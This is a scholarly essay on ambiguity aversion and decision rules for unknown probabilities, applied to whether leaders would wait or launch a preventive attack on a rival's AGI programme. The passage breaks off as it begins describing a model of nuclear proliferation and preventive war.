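# Ambiguity aversion and leaders' choices when threats cannot be quantified

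## Unknown odds and the question they pose about AGI

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Most people show it when they bet on balls from an urn. It is much less clear whether heads of government show it when they decide about war, and the race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) has made this question more important in practice. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. A leader who suspects that a rival is close to AGI may fear that the rival will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on others. The leader can wait, bargain, compete harder or attack the rival's programme, but no adviser can supply agreed odds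 for any of these options. Leaders in this position may put off action with serious drawbacks until they know more, or they may act on the worst outcome they can imagine.

### Risk and ambiguity

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Champagne makers face risk. A nearly constant share of their bottles bursts, so they count the breakage as an ordinary cost, and fire insurers treat burned buildings in much the same way. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces uncertainty, because the decision is nearly unique and there are too few similar cases to work out a frequency. Later writers call unmeasurable uncertainty ambiguity, Knightian uncertainty or deep uncertainty.

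Knight also noticed that the manufacturer both estimates how the extension will turn out and judges how much that estimate is worth. Intelligence analysts would call the second judgment analytic confidence. Two ministers may both put the chance of a rival's success at 30%, one after years of good reporting from inside the programme and the other for lack of a better number. Knight held that people's actions depend on both judgments, but he expected the quality of the information to make no difference in a simple wager. He thought a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

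### Ellsberg's two urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that most people prefer to bet on known odds. He asked them to imagine two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion unknown to the bettor. A correct bet on the colour of the next ball pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing. Within either urn, people typically did not care which colour they backed. But when Ellsberg asked which urn they would rather draw from, the majority chose the 50–50 urn both when red paid and when black paid.

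No single probability fits both choices. Let *p* be the bettor's estimate of the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn, so the chance of black is 1 − *p*. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think *p* is less than 0.5. Someone who prefers it when betting on black must think 1 − *p* is less than 0.5, which means *p* is greater than 0.5. Changing the prize or assuming the bettor dislikes risk does not resolve the contradiction, because every bet has the same two outcomes and even a very cautious person wants the better chance of $100. Ambiguity aversion is therefore distinct from risk aversion, since the bettor readily accepts a gamble known to be even.

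This conflicted with the theory of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage had set out in 1954. Savage's axioms imply that a consistent person acts as though every event had a definite probability, whatever the evidence. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, told Ellsberg they would obey the axioms even in this case. Many others, including Savage himself by Ellsberg's account, kept to their choices after Ellsberg showed them that those choices violated the axioms. Decision theorists have since written formal rules that allow such choices.

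Ellsberg's own evidence was informal. He put hypothetical questions to colleagues and others, though he could point to a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman with similar results. He found that many people stayed with the known urn for a bet on red even when its odds were slightly below even, with 49 red balls and 51 black. Letting them draw two balls from the unknown urn, one of each colour, reduced their reluctance only somewhat. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, and this ambiguity seeking is just as hard to reconcile with a single probability.

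For Ellsberg, the ambiguity of a situation depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information about it. A situation can be ambiguous even when information is plentiful, if the experts contradict one another. He expected people to find ambiguity in, among other things, the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and a rival's AGI programme involves both.

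### Preventive attack and pre-emption

A preventive attack uses force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. Pre-emption is a first strike against an enemy who seems about to strike. A government that sees its enemy fuelling missiles and fires first is pre-empting. If it bombs a reactor years before the reactor could yield material for a weapon, it is engaging in prevention. A leader considering pre-emption has to estimate what an enemy will do in the next hours or days, while prevention requires comparing two long futures, one that follows a war now and one in which the rival keeps getting stronger.

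AGI can make preventive and pre-emptive strikes look alike. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage warns that a government may feel compelled to strike first if it believes that a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. The urgency resembles that of pre-emption, but the government would be reacting to a capability the rival does not yet have, so the strike would be preventive unless the rival was also preparing to attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor, counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible means of preventive attack.

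### Four things a leader does not know

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in American national security for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. None felt able to predict the future of AI or was sure of the best course. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. A leader considering an attack on a rival's AI programme does not know at least four things: when the programme will succeed, what power success will bring, how far the rival has already got, and whether an attack would work.

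Timing is the most quantified part of the question, and the estimates differ widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress, brought its forecasts sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

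For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters on the panel, people with strong records of prediction, had a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this is only a rough guide to what any one expert believes.

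Part of the gap arises because the two groups are forecasting different things. To count as AGI for the panel, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Most of the panel must also agree that it has arrived. The AI Futures Project counts systems that may exist only inside a company, and its forecast for the superhuman researcher leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. But the AI Futures Project also expects AI to beat top experts at virtually everything sooner than the panel expects AGI, although that is a harder test of ability than beating the 90th percentile. The definitions therefore probably do not explain the whole gap.

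The panel also answered about six months earlier than Lifland and colleagues, before the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, in large part because of AI itself. That estimate was the evidence that most moved Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months before their update, even the fastest of their own model-based forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer below 4%. Progress also surprised the panel. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 lay between three and four hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model already reached three hours and six minutes while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers. A leader could average the two sets of dates, but in Ellsberg's terms the result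 would still be ambiguous, because the forecasters differ widely and some have had to revise their forecasts quickly.

The power that AGI would confer is even harder to quantify. In testimony to the US Senate titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones. Such a model might upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which could threaten the concealment that missile submarines depend on. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would free any state from mutual nuclear vulnerability. A disarming first strike is enormously complex,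 no one can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys, randomised movements and systems cut off from networks. If Fearon is right, a rival could reach AGI and still be unable to dictate terms to a nuclear power. But leaders will act on what they believe, and Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of such a strike could prompt a preventive attack even if the strike is technically infeasible.

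Intelligence services can try to find out how far a rival has got, but the ambiguity may not be the same on both sides. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes China as good at espionage and American AI projects as too poorly secured to hide their technical progress. If so, Beijing may know a good deal about what American laboratories have built. Better espionage would not settle what that work will lead to, which Beijing may still misjudge because influential people in China are more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will scale to superintelligence. Sarah Kreps considers the uncertain period before AGI more dangerous than AGI itself, because governments may misread each other's capabilities and intentions during that time.

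A leader considering an attack on a rival's AGI project may not know whether it would work. Mueller notes that a defender can harden its infrastructure, conceal its facilities and build in enough resilience to recover, and the attacker may not know which of these the rival has done. Physical destruction may also leave the model and its training recipe intact. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for an American superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. If thieves can copy these, their owner can presumably store copies in several places. The attacker would also have to guess whether the rival would retaliate. A large strike would be obvious and might bring retaliation, while a covert one might go unattributed.

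To see how these doubts compound, suppose that a leader's advisers agree only that three things each have a chance of between 20% and 80%: that the rival gets to AGI first, that AGI then brings a decisive advantage, and that the rival goes on to use that advantage for coercion. The chance of all three happening ranges from less than 1% to just over 51%, so the danger could be anything from remote to more likely than not.

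### Postponement or worst-case action

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race toward artificial general intelligence") says that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might instead discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

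The case for postponement is that an attack is costly and hard to undo, while time may bring better information. Ellsberg gives a further reason, which is that people tend to see a familiar course of action as a known risk and a departure from it as ambiguous, so ambiguity aversion often favours current policy. He added that their confidence in the familiar course may be self-deceptive. With AGI it could well be, since nobody has experience of living beside a rival that possesses it. Ambiguity aversion can therefore favour either waiting or attacking, depending on which looks more ambiguous to the leader. A leader who sees waiting as the known risk will wait, but one who sees an air raid on a mapped site as the known risk and a future under a rival's AGI as the ambiguous one may attack.

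The argument for worst-case action is that a leader with so much to lose will give the worst outcomes more weight than their likelihood warrants, or will hardly consider likelihood at all. A government that thinks its rival is on the verge of superintelligence may fear economic, technological and military subjugation, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers under such threats have sometimes resorted to preventive war.

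Evidence can distinguish the two predictions only if it separates ambiguity from the estimated size of the danger. For example, two leaders might face the same rival with the same plan of attack. One leader's four advisers all put the chance of disaster at 20%, while the other's say 5, 10, 25 and 40%, which also averages 20%. If the postponement prediction is right, the leader with the divided advisers should be less willing to attack, should ask for more intelligence, and should become readier to act once the advisers converge, even if they converge on 20%. If the worst-case prediction is right, that leader should be more willing to attack, should cite the 40% estimate as the reason, and should become less willing as the estimates converge on 20%.

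In real decisions, a leader who holds back may simply think the danger is small, expect an attack to fail, or fear retaliation. A leader who attacks may have been confident, rightly or wrongly, that disaster was coming. Either choice is evidence of how leaders respond to ambiguity only if there is some record of what the leader thought the odds were and how much the leader trusted them.

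## Decision rules for unknown probabilities

A leader who obeys Savage's axioms needs a single probability for every outcome, and advisers who disagree cannot supply one. Patients can face the same problem. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, imagine a 70-year-old couple who look up their ten-year risk of heart disease online. Five medical calculators give estimates from 25 to 53% for the husband and from 11 to 27% for the wife. They disagree this much even though such estimates can draw on the records of many patients, whereas governments have no records of earlier races to AGI.

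Decision theorists have worked out several rules for choosing without a single probability distribution. Each rule below starts from a set *C* of distributions that the leader considers plausible. EU(f, P) is the expected utility of option f under distribution P. An option's expected utility can vary across the distributions in *C*, and the rules differ in how the leader uses that range to choose.

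### A leader with two options

An invented example shows how much a leader's choice can depend on the decision rule. A leader must either attack a rival's AGI programme or wait. If the leader waits, the loss is 100 units of utility if the rival gains a decisive advantage and zero if the rival fails. The advisers' estimates of the rival's chance of success range from 0.05 to 0.35, so the expected utility of waiting lies between −35 and −5.

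An attack would end the programme. In case A, the rival cannot retaliate, and the utility of attacking is −20 for certain. In case B, the utility of attacking is 0 if the fighting stays limited and −200 if it escalates. Estimates of the chance of escalation range from 0 to 0.20, so the expected utility of attacking in case B is between −40 and 0.

Every option is worth −20 at the midpoint of its range, so a leader who used only the midpoints would be indifferent in both cases. Any preference must therefore come from how the leader handles ambiguity. Risk aversion cannot explain it, because the values are utilities, which already reflect the leader's attitude to risk. The leader regards the two probabilities as unrelated, so any estimate of the rival's success can be combined with any estimate of escalation.

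### Worst cases, best cases and weighted estimates

The worst-case rule, or maxmin expected utility, values an option at the lowest expected utility it has under any plausible distribution:

V(f) = min EU(f, P), over all P in C

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the maxmin rule its foundations in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They had Ellsberg's urns in mind. If a bettor thinks the unknown urn could hold any mixture of red and black balls, the worst case for a bet on either colour is an urn with no balls of that colour. The bettor therefore prefers the 50–50 urn for both colours.

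Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if applying this rule to some set *C*. One axiom, certainty-independence, is a weaker form of a standard requirement. It requires someone who prefers f to g to keep that preference when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same certain outcome. Another, uncertainty aversion, requires someone who is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Mixing can act as a hedge. For example, a bettor who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour has an even chance of winning, whatever the unknown urn contains.

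In case A, the worst value is −35 for waiting and −20 for attacking, so a leader who follows the rule attacks. This leader would accept any certain loss below 35 to avoid the ambiguity of waiting, up to 15 more than the loss from waiting at the midpoint. In case B, the worst value of attacking is −40, so the same leader waits.

Gilboa and Marinacci point out that information and taste together determine the set *C*, so it need not match the advisers' full range. A leader who hears estimates from 5 to 35% may act as though only those from 10 to 30% mattered. An observer who infers a narrow set from a leader's choices cannot tell whether the leader had good information or was untroubled by poor information. Gilboa and Marinacci concede that looking only at the worst member of *C* seems "almost paranoid" if *C* contains every probability the evidence allows.

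Alpha-maxmin is less extreme. It draws on a proposal that the economist Leonid Hurwicz made in 1951 and gives some weight to the best case as well:

V(f) = α · min EU(f, P) + (1 − α) · max EU(f, P)

The number α measures pessimism. When α is 1, the formula reduces to the worst-case rule, and when α is 0, the leader considers only the best case. Waiting is worth −35α − 5(1 − α) = −5 − 30α. In case A an attack is worth −20, so the leader attacks if α is above 0.5 and waits if it is below. In case B an attack is worth −40α, so the leader waits if α is above 0.5 and attacks if it is below. An optimist therefore waits in case A, betting that the rival will fail, and attacks in case B, betting that the war will stay limited.

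Neither formula allows the leader to trust one adviser more than another. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, make room for this by adding a second layer of probability. The leader gives each plausible distribution P a weight μ(P), which might reflect the credibility of the adviser who proposed it, and averages a function φ of the expected utilities:

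V(f) = Σ μ(P) · φ(EU(f, P))

If φ is a straight line, the leader is neutral towards ambiguity and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, a fall in expected utility hurts more than an equal rise helps, and the leader is ambiguity averse. The weights represent the leader's beliefs, and the shape of φ represents the leader's attitude to being unsure. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who gives a particular expert a 20% chance of being the best informed, but is much less confident in this guess than in a 20% chance in a lottery and so treats it with more caution.

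A convenient choice for φ is φ(x) = −(1/k)e^(−kx), where a larger k means stronger ambiguity aversion. Suppose the leader gives equal weight to the lowest and highest estimates. With k at 0.1, waiting is as bad as a sure loss of about 29, and attacking in case B is as bad as a sure loss of about 33. The leader therefore waits in case B but attacks in case A, where attacking brings a loss of only 20. With equal weights, any positive k leads to the same choices. As k grows, the equivalent sure losses for waiting and for attacking in case B approach their worst-case values of 35 and 40, so the worst-case rule corresponds to infinite ambiguity aversion.

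Unequal weights can change the decision. Suppose in case A the leader gives 80% of the weight to an adviser who puts the rival's chances at 5%, and 20% to one who puts them at 35%. Waiting is then as bad as a sure loss of about 12 if k is 0.01 and about 21 if k is 0.1. A mildly averse leader waits, and a strongly averse one attacks by a narrow margin. Under the worst-case rule, the first adviser's greater credibility would make no difference.

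The smooth model requires more of the leader, who has to assign probabilities to the possible probability distributions. Denti and Pomatto (2022) gave the model a new axiomatic foundation. They also studied the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true distribution, which a leader can hardly expect in a race that happens only once.

### Status-quo inertia

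The economist Truman Bewley began elsewhere in 1986, by dropping the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. In the account that Gilboa and Marinacci give of his model, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every plausible distribution. If the distributions disagree, the person has no preference. Status-quo inertia completes the model by adding a default. The person keeps to the current course s unless an alternative f beats it unanimously:

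Choose f over s only if EU(f, P) > EU(s, P) for every P in C

If waiting is the status quo, a leader who follows this rule waits in both cases. In case A, attacking is better than waiting only if the rival's chance of success is above 20%, and the advisers' estimates fall on both sides of that figure. The leader would attack only if new intelligence raised even the lowest plausible estimate above 20%, whereas a worst-case leader attacks as long as the highest estimate is above 20%. In case B, a leader who defaults to the status quo would attack only if the lowest estimate of the rival's chance of success were above 40%, which is twice the highest estimate of the chance of escalation. Better intelligence about the rival would probably not be enough unless the advisers also agreed that escalation was unlikely.

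Inertia can also prolong hostilities. Suppose a government is already sabotaging its rival's data centres, with downsides like those of the attack in case A. Stopping is not better under every estimate either, so the government continues.

Gilboa and Marinacci think that inertia might describe organisations reasonably well, though they note that many people consider it less than rational. *Rational status quo* (Wang and Gilboa, 2019) shows when inertia can be compatible with rational choice. In the paper, a decision-maker holds several theories, including the theory that the current choice is best, and keeps that choice as long as past cases support that theory over the others. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, warns that institutions which defer to the status quo may never learn whether an innovation works. He explores diversification, in which a society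 tries more than one treatment at once, as a way to learn. Diversification suits medicine better than preventive war, because a government cannot test a war on a small sample.

Unanimity is also a very strict test when third parties may intervene. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) describes an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has found another agent nearby. It can strike, collaborate or do neither, but it can never be sure who else is out there, and an unseen agent might punish a strike or reward restraint. In one example, the neighbour is a known aggressor that attacks at every step. Over a short horizon, striking is the better choice under every belief only if the agent puts the chance that an unseen party acts at no more than about 44%. Over 200 steps, the limit falls to about 4%. Collaborating and doing neither face similar limits. Once there is an even chance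 that someone unseen will act, no course is best under all beliefs unless the agent knows that every other course would destroy it. A leader who insisted on unanimity there would nearly always follow the default.

### Minimax regret

Savage suggested a further criterion, which Gilboa and Schmeidler take care to distinguish from their own. Regret is the gap between the expected utility of the chosen option and that of the best available option under the same distribution. The leader chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

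R(f) = max [best EU(g, P) − EU(f, P)], over all P in C

The rule produces a tie between waiting and attacking in both cases. In case A, the largest regret from waiting is 15, when the rival's chance of success is 35% and waiting costs 35 but an attack would have cost 20. The largest regret from attacking is also 15, when the rival's chance is 5% and waiting would have cost only 5. In case B, the largest regret from waiting is 35, when the rival's chance is 35% and an attack would have carried no risk of escalation. The largest regret from attacking is also 35, when escalation has a 20% chance and waiting would have cost only 5.

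These ties follow from the general rule that, when two options have unrelated ranges, the one with the better midpoint always has the smaller maximum regret. A leader who minimises regret in this way shows no aversion to ambiguity. The result changes if the leader ignores the probabilities and compares only the outcomes. In case A, waiting could then bring a regret of 80 and attacking only 20, so the leader attacks. In case B, waiting could bring a regret of 100 and attacking 200, so the leader waits.

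### The more ambiguous option

| Rule | Case A: attack costs a certain 20 | Case B: attack may escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Attack (−20 against −35) | Wait (−35 against −40) |
| Alpha-maxmin, α above 0.5 | Attack | Wait |
| Alpha-maxmin, α below 0.5 | Wait | Attack |
| Smooth model, averse leader, equal weights | Attack | Wait |
| Inertia, with waiting as the status quo | Wait | Wait |
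| Minimax regret over the ranges | Tie (15 against 15) | Tie (35 against 35) |

An ambiguity-averse leader avoids the option with the wider range of expected utilities, which is waiting in case A and attacking in case B. An observer might therefore think a leader who attacks in case A is reckless and one who waits in case B is cautious, even though both have the same beliefs about the rival and dislike ambiguity equally. Under inertia, the choice depends instead on what the leader regards as the current course.

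Gilboa and Marinacci advise researchers to trust only qualitative conclusions that more than one model supports. The push away from the more ambiguous option meets this standard, since it appears in the worst-case rule, in alpha-maxmin with a pessimistic α and in the smooth model. The claim that ambiguity generally produces delay does not meet it, because only inertia produces delay in both cases.

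The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar point against strong versions of the precautionary principle, which tell governments to avoid any course that might cause serious harm. Regulating a danger and leaving it alone may both cause serious harm, so the principle, taken literally, forbids both. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice the dangers on one side and overlook those on the other. A leader in case B who took the principle literally could neither wait, since the rival might gain a decisive advantage, nor attack, since the war might escalate.

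The worst-case rule avoids this deadlock by comparing how bad the worst cases are. But the comparison depends on the most extreme estimates, which are often the least well founded. In case B, if the highest estimate of escalation falls from 20% to 17%, the worst value of attacking improves from −40 to −34 and the leader attacks. An adviser who wanted war would only have to discredit the most pessimistic forecaster. Inertia also avoids the deadlock, but it does so by favouring the status quo, and Sunstein objects that inaction can be as dangerous as action.

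### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

If ambiguity aversion is a mistake, advisers should try to talk leaders out of it. Bayesians argue that a person without objective probabilities should adopt subjective ones and act on them. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the Bayesian axioms require people to have a probability but don't specify which one. A leader who chose a number arbitrarily would be basing a decision about war on it.

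With Ellsberg's unknown urn, the symmetry between the two colors suggests a 50% probability for each. There is no such symmetry between a rival reaching AGI by 2030 and not reaching it by then. Anyone who assigned 50% just because there are two possibilities would also have to assign 50% to the rival reaching AGI by 2035. Gilboa and Marinacci conclude that leaders deciding on military action are not mistaken if they do not form Bayesian probabilities.

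In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) criticize this position by looking at decisions made over time. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains the analysis. In their example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays 10. Someone who follows the worst-case rule prefers betting on black to betting on red, because the chance of black is known to be one third. The same person prefers betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow", because the chance of red or yellow is known to be two thirds.

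Now the person learns that the ball is not yellow. The bet on "red or yellow" now wins only if the ball is red, and the bet on "black or yellow" only if it is black. If the person updates every plausible distribution by Bayes's rule, the chance of black lies between one third and 1, and the chance of red between 0 and two thirds. Black has the better worst case, so the person switches from red to black. Theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe a version in which the person pays a small fee to be able to bet on "red or yellow", then switches on learning that the ball is not yellow. The person ends up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, although that bet was available free. Someone who foresaw the switch would refuse to hear whether the ball was yellow, even though the information was free.

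A leader could face the same problem. Suppose all the advisers in case A agree that the rival has an 18% chance of success. Waiting is worth −18 and attacking −20, so the leader waits. A defector from the rival's laboratory then offers to say whether success is near or far off, and is equally likely to say either. If the defector is honest, "near" means a 35% chance and "far" means 1%. If the defector is a plant, the meanings are reversed, and nobody knows how likely that is. Whatever the defector says, the plausible range becomes 1 to 35%. The worst-case value of waiting falls to −35, so the leader attacks. A leader who foresaw this would give up as much as 2 units of utility to avoid meeting the defector.

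Other rules are less vulnerable. Under inertia, the leader still waits after the meeting because the estimates fall on both sides of 20%. Minimax regret also favors waiting, since the largest regret is 15 from waiting and 19 from attacking. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude both approaches from their critique. In the smooth model, the choice depends on how averse the leader is. If the leader thinks the defector is as likely to be honest as not, waiting is equivalent to a sure loss of about 19 when k is 0.01, so the leader keeps to the plan and waits. When k is 0.1, the loss is about 28, and the leader attacks.

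A person can prevent the reversal by resolving to keep to the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein find that this makes people sensitive to sunk costs. In their example, the person can pay 3 beforehand to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. After learning that it is not yellow, the person bets on red if they paid and on black if they did not, even though the money is gone and the information and remaining bets are the same in both cases.

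Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed discarding any probabilities that would make the leader abandon the plan. To go on waiting, the leader would have to dismiss every estimate above about 56% that the defector is honest after hearing "near", and every estimate below about 44% after hearing "far". Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should respond to evidence, not to what a person had planned to do.

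Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that the reversals disappear if the set of probabilities includes every combination of a plausible belief about the next piece of news with plausible beliefs about what follows from it. For the leader, this would mean allowing from the start that the chance might be 35% whichever answer the defector gives. The leader would then attack at once, even though every adviser had agreed on 18%. The leader's choices would be consistent, but only because an agreed probability was treated as ambiguous.

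Al-Najjar and Weinstein's 2009 critique, *The ambiguity aversion literature*, drew replies from other theorists. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi argues that refusing free information reflects a trade-off that arises naturally under ambiguity. Information is valuable in itself, but receiving it may make it harder to keep to a plan. A leader who could commit the government to waiting would have no reason to avoid the defector, though few leaders can commit so firmly. The trade-off makes the refusal understandable, but refusing information is still a poor way to run an intelligence service.

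Klaus Nehring accepted much of the critique in his reply. He suggests that a rational person should look for choices that do well across the plausible probabilities and should not avoid ambiguity for its own sake. He also cautions against treating the formulas as descriptions of how people think. A theorem like Gilboa and Schmeidler's summarizes a pattern of choices, but it cannot show that anyone has a set of probabilities in mind. Hill (2020) later argued that dynamic consistency depends on which contingencies a person envisages when making the plan. On that view, a leader who decided to wait without imagining a defector had no plan for the meeting, so attacking afterwards does not break one.

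In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) granted that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. Their objection is therefore strongest against a leader who applies the worst-case rule afresh to each new report, as a leader in a long race might well do. It does not show that the leader should have started with a single probability.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute Ellsberg's results to a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, people learn to be wary of bets with unknown odds because whoever proposes the bet may know more than they do or be able to change the odds. They then mistakenly apply this habit to an urn that nobody is manipulating. A leader in an AGI race, however, does face an opponent who can change the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein agree that caution makes sense when others may be better informed and act against one's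 interests, but they would explain it with game theory, which includes the opponent's choices in the analysis, rather than as a taste for known odds.

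## Models of preventive war when a rival's progress is uncertain

Game theorists have long studied the situation that Al-Najjar and Weinstein recommend analysing, in which an opponent can change the odds. In models of preventive war, one state may be building a weapon while another watches, and each chooses with the other's incentives in mind. These models show why a rational leader might attack a rival that poses no immediate threat. But in most of them, the leader has agreed odds or can work them out.

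### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and resources, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives two reasons why they may fail. Each may have private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to honour a bargain once it has grown stronger. Fearon traces preventive war to the second problem.

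In Fearon's model, a rising state A and a declining state B divide a stake worth 1 in every period, for ever. Each period A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake from then on. Four quantities matter:

- *p₁* is A's chance of winning a war now.
- *p₂* is A's chance of winning from the next period on, and is higher than *p₁*.
- *c* is the cost of war to B.
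- *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now.

Once A is stronger, it will demand *p₂* + *c*(1 − *δ*), which leaves B just enough to keep it from fighting. A might like to promise B more, but nobody could enforce the promise. The most A can do to avoid war is let B have the whole stake in the first period. B still attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side reflects the shift in power and the right side the cost of war. If *δ* is 0.9, owning the whole stake forever is worth 10. If A's chance of victory will rise from 32% to 40%, B attacks when war costs it less than 4. If A instead gained a decisive advantage, *p₂* would be close to 1 and A could demand everything from the second period on. Peace would then be worth only 1 to B, so B would attack if war cost it less than 5.8.

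B attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it never expects A to invade. B has not misjudged anything, since both states know the odds and each other's aims. Fearon adds that A may be able to prevent war by giving up some of its new strength, if it can do so reliably. This would be difficult with AGI, because a state that surrendered a model could keep a hidden copy.

Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive war and pre-emptive attack, so the commitment problem applies even where AGI makes the two hard to tell apart. Fearon, however, doubts that this problem often causes war on its own. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing power, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

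### A hidden decision to arm

Many models of preventive war assume that a state knows in advance how much stronger its rival will become. In Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014), the shift in power depends on a military investment by the rival that the state may fail to detect. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If it can stay hidden, the rival may try to present its new power as a fait accompli, and the state, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence.

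A simple game with invented numbers shows how uncertainty about a rival's progress leads to mistaken wars. A rival can arm in secret, which reduces its payoff by 10. If it succeeds, it gains 100 and the observer loses 100. War reduces the observer's payoff by 20 and the rival's by 50, and it stops any programme. If the rival arms, the observer has a 50% chance of finding proof, in which case it attacks. If the observer finds nothing, it has to guess whether the rival has armed.

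The rival would be more inclined to arm if the observer never attacked without proof, but would have no reason to arm if the observer always attacked, which would make the attacks pointless. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the rival arms a third of the time, and the observer attacks 60% of the time when it finds no evidence of arming. Four in five of these attacks hit a rival that is not arming. This proportion rises as war becomes less harmful to the observer, reaching nine in ten when the observer's loss from war falls to 10. Better intelligence can prevent these mistaken attacks, because the rival no longer gains from arming once the chance of detection exceeds 60%.

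A state wrongly suspected of building a bomb might admit inspectors to prove its innocence. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, study a state that wants a nuclear bomb and an enemy that wants to prevent it. The enemy can demand that the state open its facilities, or it can launch a pinpoint strike if its imperfect intelligence indicates that the state has a bomb or will soon have one. Only the suspected state knows whether inspection would be very damaging, so a refusal does not prove that it is building a bomb. The enemy acts cautiously if its intelligence is fairly accurate and aggressively if it is less accurate.

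Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*, add uncertainty about what the suspected state wants. It may refuse inspection to deter an attack, or it may have no bomb and hope to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. The state's enemy sometimes attacks even though the state has built no bomb and the enemy's intelligence has correctly found none. An AGI developer might similarly refuse inspection to protect its trade secrets, even if it was far from success.

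In these models, a state considering an attack knows how often its intelligence is wrong, so it faces risk rather than ambiguity. Its decision to attack depends on how it weighs one kind of error against another, and a leader with no aversion to ambiguity would behave in the same way. The models therefore don't show that ambiguity aversion leads to attack, although they seem to support the prediction that poor information encourages it.

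### A programme whose progress is hidden

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models when an observer would attack a two-stage nuclear programme. In each period, investment has a probability *ε* of moving the programme from the first stage to the second and, once it is there, a probability *λ* of producing a weapon. The observer also has a fixed chance in each period of learning which stage the programme has reached.

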